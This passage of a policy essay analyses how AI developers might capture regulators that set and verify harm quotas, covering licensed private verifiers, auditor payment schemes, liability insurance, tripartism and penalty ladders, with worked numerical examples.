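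Thirty-eight organisations, including companies, advocacy groups and universities, accounted for 55% of the cases in which a commenter cited its own work. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. This might simply reflect how quickly AI research moves. But if a developer cites its own unpublished test to argue for a lower estimate of harm, the quota setter needs the data behind it and enough time to repeat the test.

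Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether any of this evidence changed a regulator's mind, because many of the 40 proposals and requests haven't led to a rule. The research they cite on other US regulation is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but in a study of 854 rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

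The studies of telephone prices could get closer to an answer because 48 states each set the same kind of price over several years, while campaign contributions varied. AI has too few rules for that kind of study, but a researcher could compare successive drafts of one rule with the wording that companies had asked for and the dates of their meetings with officials. If officials narrowed a definition of harm a week after a developer proposed the same wording, that would be far better evidence of influence than a count of lobbyists. The researcher would still have to ask whether the developer was right that the definition should be narrower.

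## Should AI developers choose and pay their own auditors?

A government that can't afford hundreds of AI testers could license private firms to do the work. Under most of the American proposals, the developer would choose and pay the firm that audits it, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Six large companies have also promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and they can pick firms that no government has licensed.

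### The case for licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in current AI rules. Legislators and agencies struggle to translate a goal such as fair hiring into technical requirements, and the technology may have changed by the time they do. Governments have therefore relied on outside bodies that write technical standards. But many of the decisions are about values, such as how much health risk to accept for faster innovation, and voters can't hold an industry committee accountable for them.

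They propose a market in regulation. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The outcome could be a principle or a number, such as a limit on how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions. A numerical limit would be very close to a harm quota. Private regulators would compete to find better methods, such as software that continually samples the bank's transactions, and the government would audit their results. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably have to buy such a service, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry.

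*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making the scheme voluntary. Developers that met a private body's standard would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. The rules would apply to whole companies, because developers update models almost weekly and a rule written for one model soon goes out of date. That would suit a harm quota, since a company couldn't escape its limit by moving the harm to a different model.

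Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation, which calls the private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. According to Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state would license the IVOs and set safety goals after consulting the public. The IVOs would write technical criteria and certify models whose developers volunteered. Certified models would get a seal of approval, and the state could add legal protection. For that protection, Fathom proposes a "rebuttable presumption", according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken more than ordinary care unless the victim proved otherwise.

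IVOs would do part of the quota setter's job as well as verification. If a state asked for a low risk of AI-enabled fraud, the IVO would decide which frauds to count, over what period and with which tests. Those choices largely define the unit of harm, so a developer that could choose its IVO could also choose between definitions of harm.

### From proposal to law

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how far American legislators have taken the idea:

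| Scheme | Status | Who licenses the verifiers | Must developers take part? | What certification earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Introduced in July 2026 | Federal government | Yes, the largest ones | Compliance with the law |
| SB 813, California | Failed in 2026 | State attorney general | No | A shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | No | Help in court, but not a full shield |
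| Virginia | A state commission is to study IVOs | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which grouped independent verification with transparency rules and whistleblower protection. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a Fathom author in the Washington Examiner, called verification under that draft an "independent crash test of the products themselves", rather than a check on whether a lab had kept its word. But LawAI describes the FRONTIER Act's IVOs as auditing developers' risk-management efforts, which sounds more like a check on procedures. A harm quota would need product testing and much more, because a developer can follow every procedure while its models do increasing damage.

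Advocates often compare IVOs with the checks in older industries. In an August 2026 essay in Fortune, Andrew Freedman of Fathom and Gillian Hadfield point out that drug companies don't decide whether their own trial results are good enough, and that public companies don't decide whether their accounts deserve a clean audit. The second example is less reassuring, because a public company chooses and pays its accounting firm, while a drug company can't choose its regulator.

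### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't require a licensed auditor at all. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) explains, its two pages ask each company for four layers of protection:

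1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team that checks the controls.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

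*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an auditor, form its internal team and publish a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. The companies will write their own minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will presumably apply them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

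Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, a developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope that excludes the worst risks, and publish a favourable report. Desai is an interested party because she runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for auditors and accreditation where appropriate, which established firms like hers would easily meet.

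Another interested party, an auditor of technology companies, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and says that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This fits Stigler's view that professions seek limits on entry. But these auditors know their market well, and their fear of losing work to careless competitors supports the argument that developers may not choose the strictest firm.

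Other professions have more developed rules than AI auditing does. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups, suggests public registers of auditors, regular competence tests, published disciplinary decisions and a way for whistleblowers to complain. These would help remove dishonest or incompetent auditors, but an auditor who is only slightly more lenient than competitors would probably stay on the register.

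Under the accord, even a demanding auditor would check whether a company's controls work, not count how many people its models hurt. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor found.

### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

LawAI objects that an IVO chosen and paid by the developer has a financial reason to be lenient. The legal protection that comes with certification strengthens that incentive. For example, if a developer expects to lose $200 million a year in lawsuits and a certificate would halve that, certification is worth $100 million a year to it. An audit might cost $2 million, so the developer would gladly pay twice that to an IVO that was likely to certify it, and a stricter IVO would lose its $2 million fee.

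Even if every IVO were honest, a developer could apply to several and use only a favourable result, as bond issuers could with ratings. The state could prevent this by making developers disclose every application, including the failures.

Supporters of letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors know that auditors might compete for clients by lowering their standards. Hadfield and Freedman discuss this race to the bottom in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against it, and Fathom would revoke the licence of any independent verification organisation (IVO) that lost its independence from industry. Supporters expect competition to reward quality because the government would compare each IVO's results with the outcomes it asked for.

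This disagreement depends on whether the government can see those outcomes. It could probably tell if one IVO's clients approved far more fraudulent payments than another's, but it would have much more trouble comparing IVOs on catastrophes. A strict IVO might certify only models with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, while a lenient one accepted a one in 100 chance. If the lenient IVO had only one certified model at a time, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster among its clients. In that case, both IVOs would have spotless records, and the lenient one would have more customers.

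Buyers of AI could also push for strict audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded an institute to promote independent audits, told Fortune (2026) in January that large businesses may demand them before they buy a model. That would help with faults that hurt the buyer, such as a model leaking the company's files. But a bank has much less reason to care whether criminals use the same model to cheat strangers.

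### Paying auditors to stay alert

Governments could change the incentive by paying the auditors themselves, but the form of payment matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) compares two payment schemes in a mathematical model. In the model, the government can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. AI companies can, and they decide how safe to be after seeing how good their auditor is.

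In the main example, companies race for a prize, and one that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of disaster. If the prize is worth 100 per period at the safe speed, two careful companies can expect about 50 each. A reckless company racing a careful one always finishes first and has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, so it can expect 100 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 60. If both are reckless, each can expect only 30. Each company does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful. An auditor who catches 60% of reckless companies and slows them to half the safe speed reduces the expected payoff from racing a careful rival recklessly from 60 to below 50, so safety becomes the better choice.

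A careful auditor has to spend more on staff and tools. Suppose this extra cost is 1, the government's payment is 1.2, and a careless auditor catches nobody. The first scheme is a bounty, which the government pays only when an auditor catches a reckless company. The second is a payment that every auditor gets up front, but has to return if it misses a reckless company. The auditors' profits are then:

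| What the AI companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Returnable payment, careful auditor | Returnable payment, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always behave recklessly | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Behave safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

As the last row shows, bounties fail because a careful auditor deters companies from being reckless and then has no one to catch for a bounty. Raising the bounty to 2 would make careful auditing profitable while companies were reckless, but the auditor's payoff would return to −1 as soon as they adapted. In the long run, auditors stop investing and companies become reckless again.

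With the returnable payment, a careful auditor earns money for deterring bad behaviour even when there is none to find. If g is the payment and p is the chance that a careless auditor catches a reckless company, careful auditing pays when

g − 1 > g × p², or g > 1 / (1 − p²)

The chance is squared because companies race in pairs and the auditor has to catch both. If a careless auditor catches no companies, any payment above 1 is enough. If it catches half of them, the payment has to exceed 1.33. Mixing the two schemes is risky, because careful auditing collapsed when bounties made up 20% of the money.

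The returnable payment works only if the government finds out what auditors missed, and Bova et al. say the government would need to monitor AI companies itself. Their formula assumes that it always finds out. If it learned of only one miss in ten, a careless auditor who caught nobody would keep the payment nine times out of ten. To make a careful audit worthwhile, the payment would then have to be more than ten times the extra cost of doing one, or more than $10 million if a proper audit costs $1 million more. Existing counts of AI harm are so incomplete that the government may learn of even fewer than one miss in ten.

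The main model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. The payments do less good when there are only ten AI companies, and there may be even fewer companies developing frontier models. Reducing the number of auditors to ten makes no difference.

Bova et al. argue that even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of the auditors in a large market, though they don't model regulatory capture. Their argument is reassuring if the government assigns the auditor, as in Gujarat, but a developer that chooses its own needs only one auditor willing to favour it. They also expect AI companies to pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably. In the IVO proposals, the developer's fee is the verifier's main income, so the government would have no payment to take back.

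In the model, a government regulator with the same detection rate prevents more recklessness than private auditors do. Private auditors have better overall results only because they stop looking for reckless companies when catching them isn't profitable, which avoids punishing companies for risks that society would accept. But this advantage shrinks when AI does a lot of damage to outsiders, and that damage would be the reason for having a harm quota.

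### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI would replace IVOs with mandatory liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money on claims. An IVO that made the same mistake would lose a client or, at worst, its licence. Trout (2024) proposed a related scheme in which developers of the largest models would pay into a disaster insurance programme before each training run. The fee would rise with the risk, estimated mainly from compute.

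Insurers have improved safety in other industries. American car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Workplace injuries halved between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers liable and insurers sent in inspectors. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The estimate in a government report was once every 20,000. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has an interest in the case for insurance. The nuclear example is still impressive, because insurers had very little data and a strong reason to get the number right. The fall in injuries is weaker evidence, since better machinery would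 have helped too.

An insurer gains nothing from preventing losses above its policy limit. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $2 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year but the insurer's expected payout is only $20 million. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer would have no reason to insist on it.

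Many insurers don't want to cover even the $2 billion. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that insurers will exclude some or all uses of AI when business policies are renewed, because they find the risks too varied and obscure to price. Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face, let alone for a catastrophe. If a law required cover that nobody would sell, the government would have to provide it, lower the requirement or stop the developers from operating. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, the US government had to support the market for terrorism cover.

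Large companies could also insure themselves through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks, but the developer would then own the insurer that judges its risks. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a good reason to demand that they take care. A proposal in Lawfare would similarly make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay.

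But if a mutual also measured harm for a quota, the companies under the quota would own the body measuring their harm. They would all gain if it ignored types of harm that rarely lead to a lawsuit, and they could set safety conditions that favored existing members over newcomers. American law shields insurers from much antitrust enforcement, although Trout says the mutual couldn't exclude an AI company arbitrarily. As a fallback, he proposes a joint-underwriting company, a pool that the government would more or less force insurers to join. It would be more independent of the developers but probably more expensive.

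Insurers also measure liability rather than harm. Someone who loses $300 to a well-written scam won't sue the company whose model wrote it, so the insurer has no reason to count the loss. Trout admits that insurers sometimes get a better return from paying for lawyers than from paying for safety. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. To address this, he proposes disclosure rules and liability that doesn't depend on proving negligence.

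Shielding certified developers from lawsuits would make this worse. An insurer pays only when the developer is liable, so the shield would remove insurers' reason to inspect those developers. A legislature that wanted both IVOs and insurance would have to reward certification in some other way.

### Which audits should a government do itself?

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, looks at who audits nine regulated areas, including passenger aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks were severe and uncertain, the checks were expensive, and auditors needed sensitive information. Private firms did more where there were many products to check and the tests were standard, as with radio devices.

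They conclude from this that a government should first ask how critical the audit is, then ask who has the staff and access to do it, and finally choose an auditor with the right mix of independence and capacity. They would let a company choose its auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. For AI, they suggest that private firms under public oversight could check a developer's governance, most of its security, and its models' scores on standard benchmarks. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should handle tests for the most serious dangers, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings.

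By that reasoning, a developer shouldn't choose who estimates its expected harm. The risks are uncertain, there is no agreed method, and the estimate may require details that would help an attacker. Private firms could do some of the routine work, such as sorting a random sample of conversations by a written rule.

However, the study shows who audits each industry, not whether the audits work. In this comparison, an industry that had successfully lobbied for private auditors would look the same as one suited to them. Some of the measurements are also crude. Stein and colleagues judged public concern by the number of Google News results and uncertainty partly by the length of technical standards. Their conclusion is a sensible starting point, but nine cases can't establish that public auditors would be better at measuring AI harm.

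Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing would also require hundreds of staff in the United States or the EU, based on a $25 billion AI industry in 2024, and that testing for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen. At $200,000 each, 200 auditors would cost $40 million a year, about four times the budget of the federal centre that tests AI. They would also need technical expertise. At the US Food and Drug Administration, more than 70% of the staff on auditing teams are technical specialists.

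A government could instead appoint private auditors and decide whether to rehire them. Stein and colleagues expect auditors to compete on quality if the government decides whether to rehire them, and on leniency if the developer does. The Gujarat experiment supports this, because the same firms reported more violations when the plants they audited hadn't chosen them. Appointing auditors would take fewer public employees than having the government do every audit itself, but public tendering is slow and the government would still need staff who could recognise a bad audit. It would also give ministers more influence over the results, and the White House has already paused the federal centre's reports once.

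## What would make capture harder, and is a partly captured quota better than none?

A government that appoints AI auditors itself protects only the measurement of harm from capture. Developers could still lobby for a narrow unit of harm or a high limit, and an accurate count would do little to restrain them if the regulator couldn't punish them for exceeding the limit. So each of the four jobs needs its own protection, as does the institution that does them. All these safeguards have drawbacks, and companies can use some of the safeguards to their own advantage.

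### Separating the quota setter from the verifier

In the first worked example, the firm needed both a narrow definition of harm and weak measurement to appear compliant. If one body defined harm and another measured it, the firm would have had to win over both.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that splitting tasks and monitoring tools among several self-interested regulators can leave each with less room to do favours for industry, because each holds only part of the information. The result depends on how regulators and the firm make secret deals. In the model, the regulators propose the deals, and the firm accepts them whatever its private characteristics.

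Separation won't stop a firm that can distort one number far enough. A meter that detected only 60% of the 160 units in that example would show 96, inside the quota of 100, even if the definition of harm hadn't been weakened. Separation can also spread expertise too thinly. Moss and Carpenter cite Nolan McCarty's argument that in very complex industries even a well-meaning regulator may not know enough, and that dividing the work could make each agency more dependent on industry insiders. If Congress split the American testing centre's $10 million a year between two bodies, both would probably borrow the developers' tests. A legislature that can't pay for two competent staffs might do better to write the unit of harm into law and spend the whole budget on measurement.

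The quota setter should also publish its reasons, the alternatives it rejected and every draft that a company sent it. Steven Croley's case studies, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, suggest that public notice and comment help weaker groups most, because companies would find out what an agency was planning anyway. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, is less sure. She points out in the Texas Law Review (2010) that the parties with the most money are often best placed to use such procedures, and that some of the procedures in US consumer-safety law ended up helping industry. A page limit on submissions would slightly reduce the richer parties' advantage.

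Regular reviews of the quota would make capture harder, since a company would have to win the same argument every few years. But each review would also give the company another chance to loosen a strict limit.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose adding a public-interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the company, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. In a factory, for example, an elected union safety representative would accompany the inspector and could take the employer to court if the inspector didn't.

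They start from the premise that the same conditions allow both cooperation and capture. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they were more cooperative, and less inclined to prosecute, when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors came from the industry. A frontier AI regulator would probably fit that description closely.

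Cooperation is still worth having. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm has to reduce its sulphur pollution:

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, for $2 million | 125 tons removed, for $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, for $1 million | 75 tons removed, for $3 million |

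Whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict. If both follow those incentives, they remove 75 tons for $3 million, whereas cooperating would remove 100 tons for $2 million.

A regulator with some sympathy for the firm can escape this trap, because it won't insist on the expensive equipment once the firm has found a cheaper way to clean up. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", but by Carpenter and Moss's definition it isn't capture, since the public gains. Sympathy does damage when the firm evades and the regulator stays flexible, because then only 50 tons are removed. Reiss (2012) similarly argues that companies with close relationships to a regulator can help it avoid unintended damage, and that it is an empirical question when such relationships serve the public.

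A public-interest group with the right to sue can punish a firm when the regulator won't. It also makes silence more expensive, because the firm has to win over the group as well as the regulator. Suppose silence about an excess is worth $40 million to a developer, and winning over each body that could expose it costs $15 million. The developer would pay $15 million to silence a regulator alone, or $30 million to silence a regulator and one group, but not $45 million to silence a regulator and two groups. Ayres and Braithwaite think the cost could be higher still, because some activists won't sell out at any price, and if a group's leaders do, its members can replace them or start a new group.

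That calculation assumes that a group costs as much to win over as a regulator, but a group seems likely to cost less. A charity with a budget of $1 million might change its priorities for a donation far below $15 million, and nobody would need to mention the excess. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case purely theoretical, and they also worry about groups that prefer a glorious fight to a useful settlement. Scholz found that workplace-safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where workers were more involved, though poor enforcement may have led the workers to complain.

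For AI, a group would need public money to hire technical staff, and it would have to be banned from taking gifts from developers. It could be a business group rather than a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car-rental firms might be the right group to contest the quality of cars, and by the same logic a bankers' association could contest a developer's fraud figures. But they designed the single seat for enforcing settled rules and think it too narrow for writing new ones, so the quota setter should hear from several groups.

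Full access would also expose trade secrets and methods of attack. A government could give security clearance to a few of each group's experts, but then the officials who grant clearance would be choosing the industry's critics.

### Making a false measurement expensive

Gujarat's experience supports assigning verifiers and paying them centrally. Each part of that system has a cost, and a determined developer could still find a way around it:

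| Safeguard | Cost | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Assign verifiers at random | The best-qualified verifier may not get the job | Lobby over who is allowed on the list |
| Pay them from a common pool | Higher fees, and staff to manage the pool | Press for a fee too low to cover a proper test |
| Repeat some of the measurements | A second team with the same access | Find out in advance what the team will repeat |
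| Look for results bunched just below the limit | Little, but the test needs many results | Report figures well below the limit |

Random assignment protects less when only three firms can do the work, because a developer can cultivate all three. AI verification would therefore depend heavily on back-checks. In the earlier bribery example, a verifier could receive up to $20 million for its silence. If a second team rechecked one report in five, as in Gujarat, and caught every false report it checked, getting caught would have to cost the verifier $100 million to outweigh the bribe. If the team rechecked every report, $20 million would be enough. There are so few frontier developers that a government could probably afford to repeat every measurement that decides whether a developer is over its quota.

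A test for bunching compares the number of results just below the limit with the number just above it. If the limit is 100 units, then without manipulation, results between 90 and 100 should be about as common as results between 100 and 110. Suppose a body finds 30 in the lower band and 6 in the upper one. If each result were equally likely to land in either band, chance would put at least 30 of the 36 in the lower band only about once in 29,000 times. With only six results, chance would put at least five below the limit 11% of the time, so a split of five to one wouldn't prove manipulation. The body should therefore run the test on hundreds of monthly results for individual products rather than a handful of annual totals.

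Honest developers can bunch there too, so a suspicious pattern is a good reason to send in the second team but not to impose a fine.

### Penalties that a regulator can use

If a regulator's only penalty is to take a model offline, it will hesitate to use it once millions of people and businesses depend on the model. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the same problem with television licences. Taking a station off the air is so drastic that the threat is believable only for extraordinary offences, so a very harsh law can go largely unenforced.

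They recommend a ladder of penalties. The regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, fines, prosecution, suspension and loss of the licence. The regulator moves up the ladder when the company resists and back down when it cooperates. For a harm quota, the early steps might be a charge for each excess unit and a smaller quota the following year, with a halt to new releases near the top.

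The ladder gives officials a lot of discretion, and a company would try to influence how far they go. A legislature could make the first charge automatic once a second measurement confirms the excess, and require the regulator to publish an explanation whenever it decides not to go further. The drawback is that automatic charges will sometimes punish an honest mistake.

### Money, jobs and the right to publish

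Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001, said Congress constantly threatened to cut the agency's budget when it pursued aggressive rules. Barkow thinks a compulsory levy on the industry is a better way to fund a regulator. The Federal Reserve, for example, charges its member banks, so neither Congress nor the president can withhold its funding.

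A levy works badly if companies can choose which regulator to pay. Two US bank regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, were funded by fees from banks, and banks could switch regulators with little effect on their business. The two agencies competed for that income by overriding state consumer-protection laws.

The levy on AI developers should also be based on something like revenue or computing power rather than measured harm, because a levy based on harm would bring the body more money when it found more harm. The body would need a reserve because the industry is so small. If five developers each paid $8 million toward a $40 million budget, losing one would remove a fifth of the money. Barkow accepts that independent funding sacrifices some democratic control.

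She would also keep the job of promoting an industry away from its regulator. The US Forest Service was supposed to produce timber and conserve forests, and it put timber first. Short-term economic results are easier to see than slow damage to the public, so an agency with both jobs tends to favour the industry. The American AI testing centre has a similar double mission, since it also defends American developers against foreign rules.

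Rules on pay and later employment are harder to get right. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits, had several of the protections that Barkow discusses. It was funded by a levy, its members earned more than SEC commissioners, and people who left could be barred from practising before the board for up to a year. Its staff still leaked inspection plans to KPMG because they hoped to get jobs there. A ban on appearing before your old colleagues doesn't stop you from joining a company you used to inspect. Barkow says that such limits hardly remove the temptation, though she thinks they help a little.

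In the model by De Chiara and Schwarz, a longer cooling-off period can make capture easier or harder to prevent. The wait makes a future job less valuable to an expert today, but it also postpones what the firm has to pay, so the firm can credibly promise a higher salary. The result depends on which effect is larger, and a badly chosen period can leave everyone worse off.

Their own remedy, which lets experts join the industry only after reporting evidence against the firm, could tempt AI testers to exaggerate faults. A government could instead let testers take a job with a developer only if second measurements had confirmed their reports on its models. The people doing the second measurements would need a different career path, because otherwise the developer could reward them instead. Some good testers would refuse to work under such a rule, so the body would have to pay more.

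Publication needs legal protection because officials can tell a testing body to stop, as the White House showed in June. A law could set a deadline for publishing every result. It should allow few exceptions, because developers would be tempted to describe embarrassing findings as dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that publicity weakens industry influence. Moss and Carpenter recall that Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national coverage of contamination at Love Canal in New York State. They also cite research finding that legislators in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns when a vote followed an exposé on the same subject. An annual table of harm estimates won't attract that sort of attention, but reporters could use it as a starting point.

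Legislators close to the industry may not want these safeguards. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, warns that her reforms may be politically infeasible for agencies that an industry has already captured. He proposes a unit in the executive branch to investigate and document capture. He also suggests that the government should have to carry out the unit's recommendations unless Congress formally objects, so that inaction would no longer protect the industry. But a unit inside the executive branch would be badly placed to investigate pressure from the White House. It would be easier to build the safeguards into a new AI body from the start, before developers have allowances to defend.

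### The case for having no regulator

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws the opposite conclusion and treats the risk of capture as a reason to avoid new AI regulation. Its argument uses the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their competition. In AI, sincere safety advocates would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. Even if the developers were honest and agreed with the advocates, they could still benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

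R Street thinks large developers have a strong motive to capture regulators. The lead in frontier AI has moved among five or six companies, and the quality-adjusted price of AI models has fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under that pressure may well seek relief from the government. R Street would rely on competing private bodies to write and enforce rules. These bodies would know more about particular models than a federal agency does, and any that gave worthless assurances would lose customers.

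The motive is plausible, and Buchanan and Tullock described the same one for pollution limits. The proposed alternative is less convincing. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as a success of private governance, but before 2008 those agencies competed partly by inflating ratings. Customers also have little reason to punish a private body when the models it certifies harm strangers.

R Street also treats a law that helps large companies as the same as one they lobbied for, but the two are different under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The law's design matters too. A costly licence for every developer could keep newcomers out, but a quota that exempted small companies until their models did substantial harm would be much harder to use against them.

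Moss and Carpenter would consider abolition only for strong capture, and they find little credible evidence of strong capture. They compare abolition as a general remedy to treating heart failure by killing the patient. McCarty's work supports them on one point, since rules that favor industry because regulators need its knowledge may still be better for the public than a ban or no rules at all.

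This optimism is based mostly on evidence from American agencies that regulate many companies in long-established industries. An AI body would face a few very rich developers that hold most of the evidence, so strong capture could be more likely than usual.

### When a captured quota helps and when it hurts

A partly captured quota can reduce harm or increase it, depending on what else changes when it takes effect. Suppose AI would cause 160 units of harm a year without regulation. A quota free of capture would cover every kind of harm and hold the total to 100. A partly captured quota would have the same limit, but its narrow definition of harm would leave out 30 units, so the true total would be 130.

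Now suppose that developers who comply with the captured quota also get a shield against lawsuits. The shield covers every kind of harm, including the kinds the quota doesn't count. Lawsuits had been the main reason to prevent those, so developers take less care and the uncounted harm grows from 30 units to 80. All of these figures are illustrative, and so is the assumption that the quota costs as much to run and comply with as 10 units of harm:

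| Regime | Official count | Uncounted harm | True total | Net benefit compared with no quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | None | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Honest quota | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Partly captured quota | 100 | 30 | 130 | 20 |
| Partly captured quota with a liability shield | 100 | 80 | 180 | −30 |

The captured quota is worth keeping until the shield is added, after which the public would be better off with no quota. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, the shield turns weak capture into strong capture. The official count is 100 under all three quotas, so a legislator who looked only at that number couldn't tell them apart.

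With these figures, uncounted harm could grow by 20 units, from 30 to 50, before the quota stopped being worthwhile. Whether a real shield would do that much damage depends on how much care developers take now because they fear lawsuits. That fear probably adds very little care over small scams, because victims rarely sue, but it could add a great deal over deaths and large business losses. A legislature that wants to reward certification with a shield could limit the shield to harms that the quota counts, so that developers could still be sued for uncounted harm.

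A captured quota can weaken other protections in the same way. A federal quota might override stricter state laws, as the bank regulators did to attract fees. Banks might spend less on their own fraud checks if official figures were low, much as false pollution readings seem to have left people in China less protected.

A fair assessment also compares harm under the quota with the harm that would have occurred without it, which might not have stayed at 160. If newcomers with safer models would have brought harm down to 120, a captured quota that kept them out and held harm at 130 would be worse than none, even though harm fell after the quota began.

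Legislators may also have a choice between a captured quota now and an honest one later. Suppose the honest quota would take three years to negotiate, and ignore the running costs. The captured quota would prevent 30 units a year, or 90 before the honest one began. The honest quota would then prevent 60 a year and catch up at the end of the sixth year. If legislators expect to fix the captured quota before then, they should start with it, much as the EU began with a loose carbon cap and later tightened it. If developers would receive free permits that they could defend for decades, waiting would be better. Permits that expire after two or three years would make an early start much safer, because developers would have to ask for new ones and the quota setter could correct the definition before issuing them.
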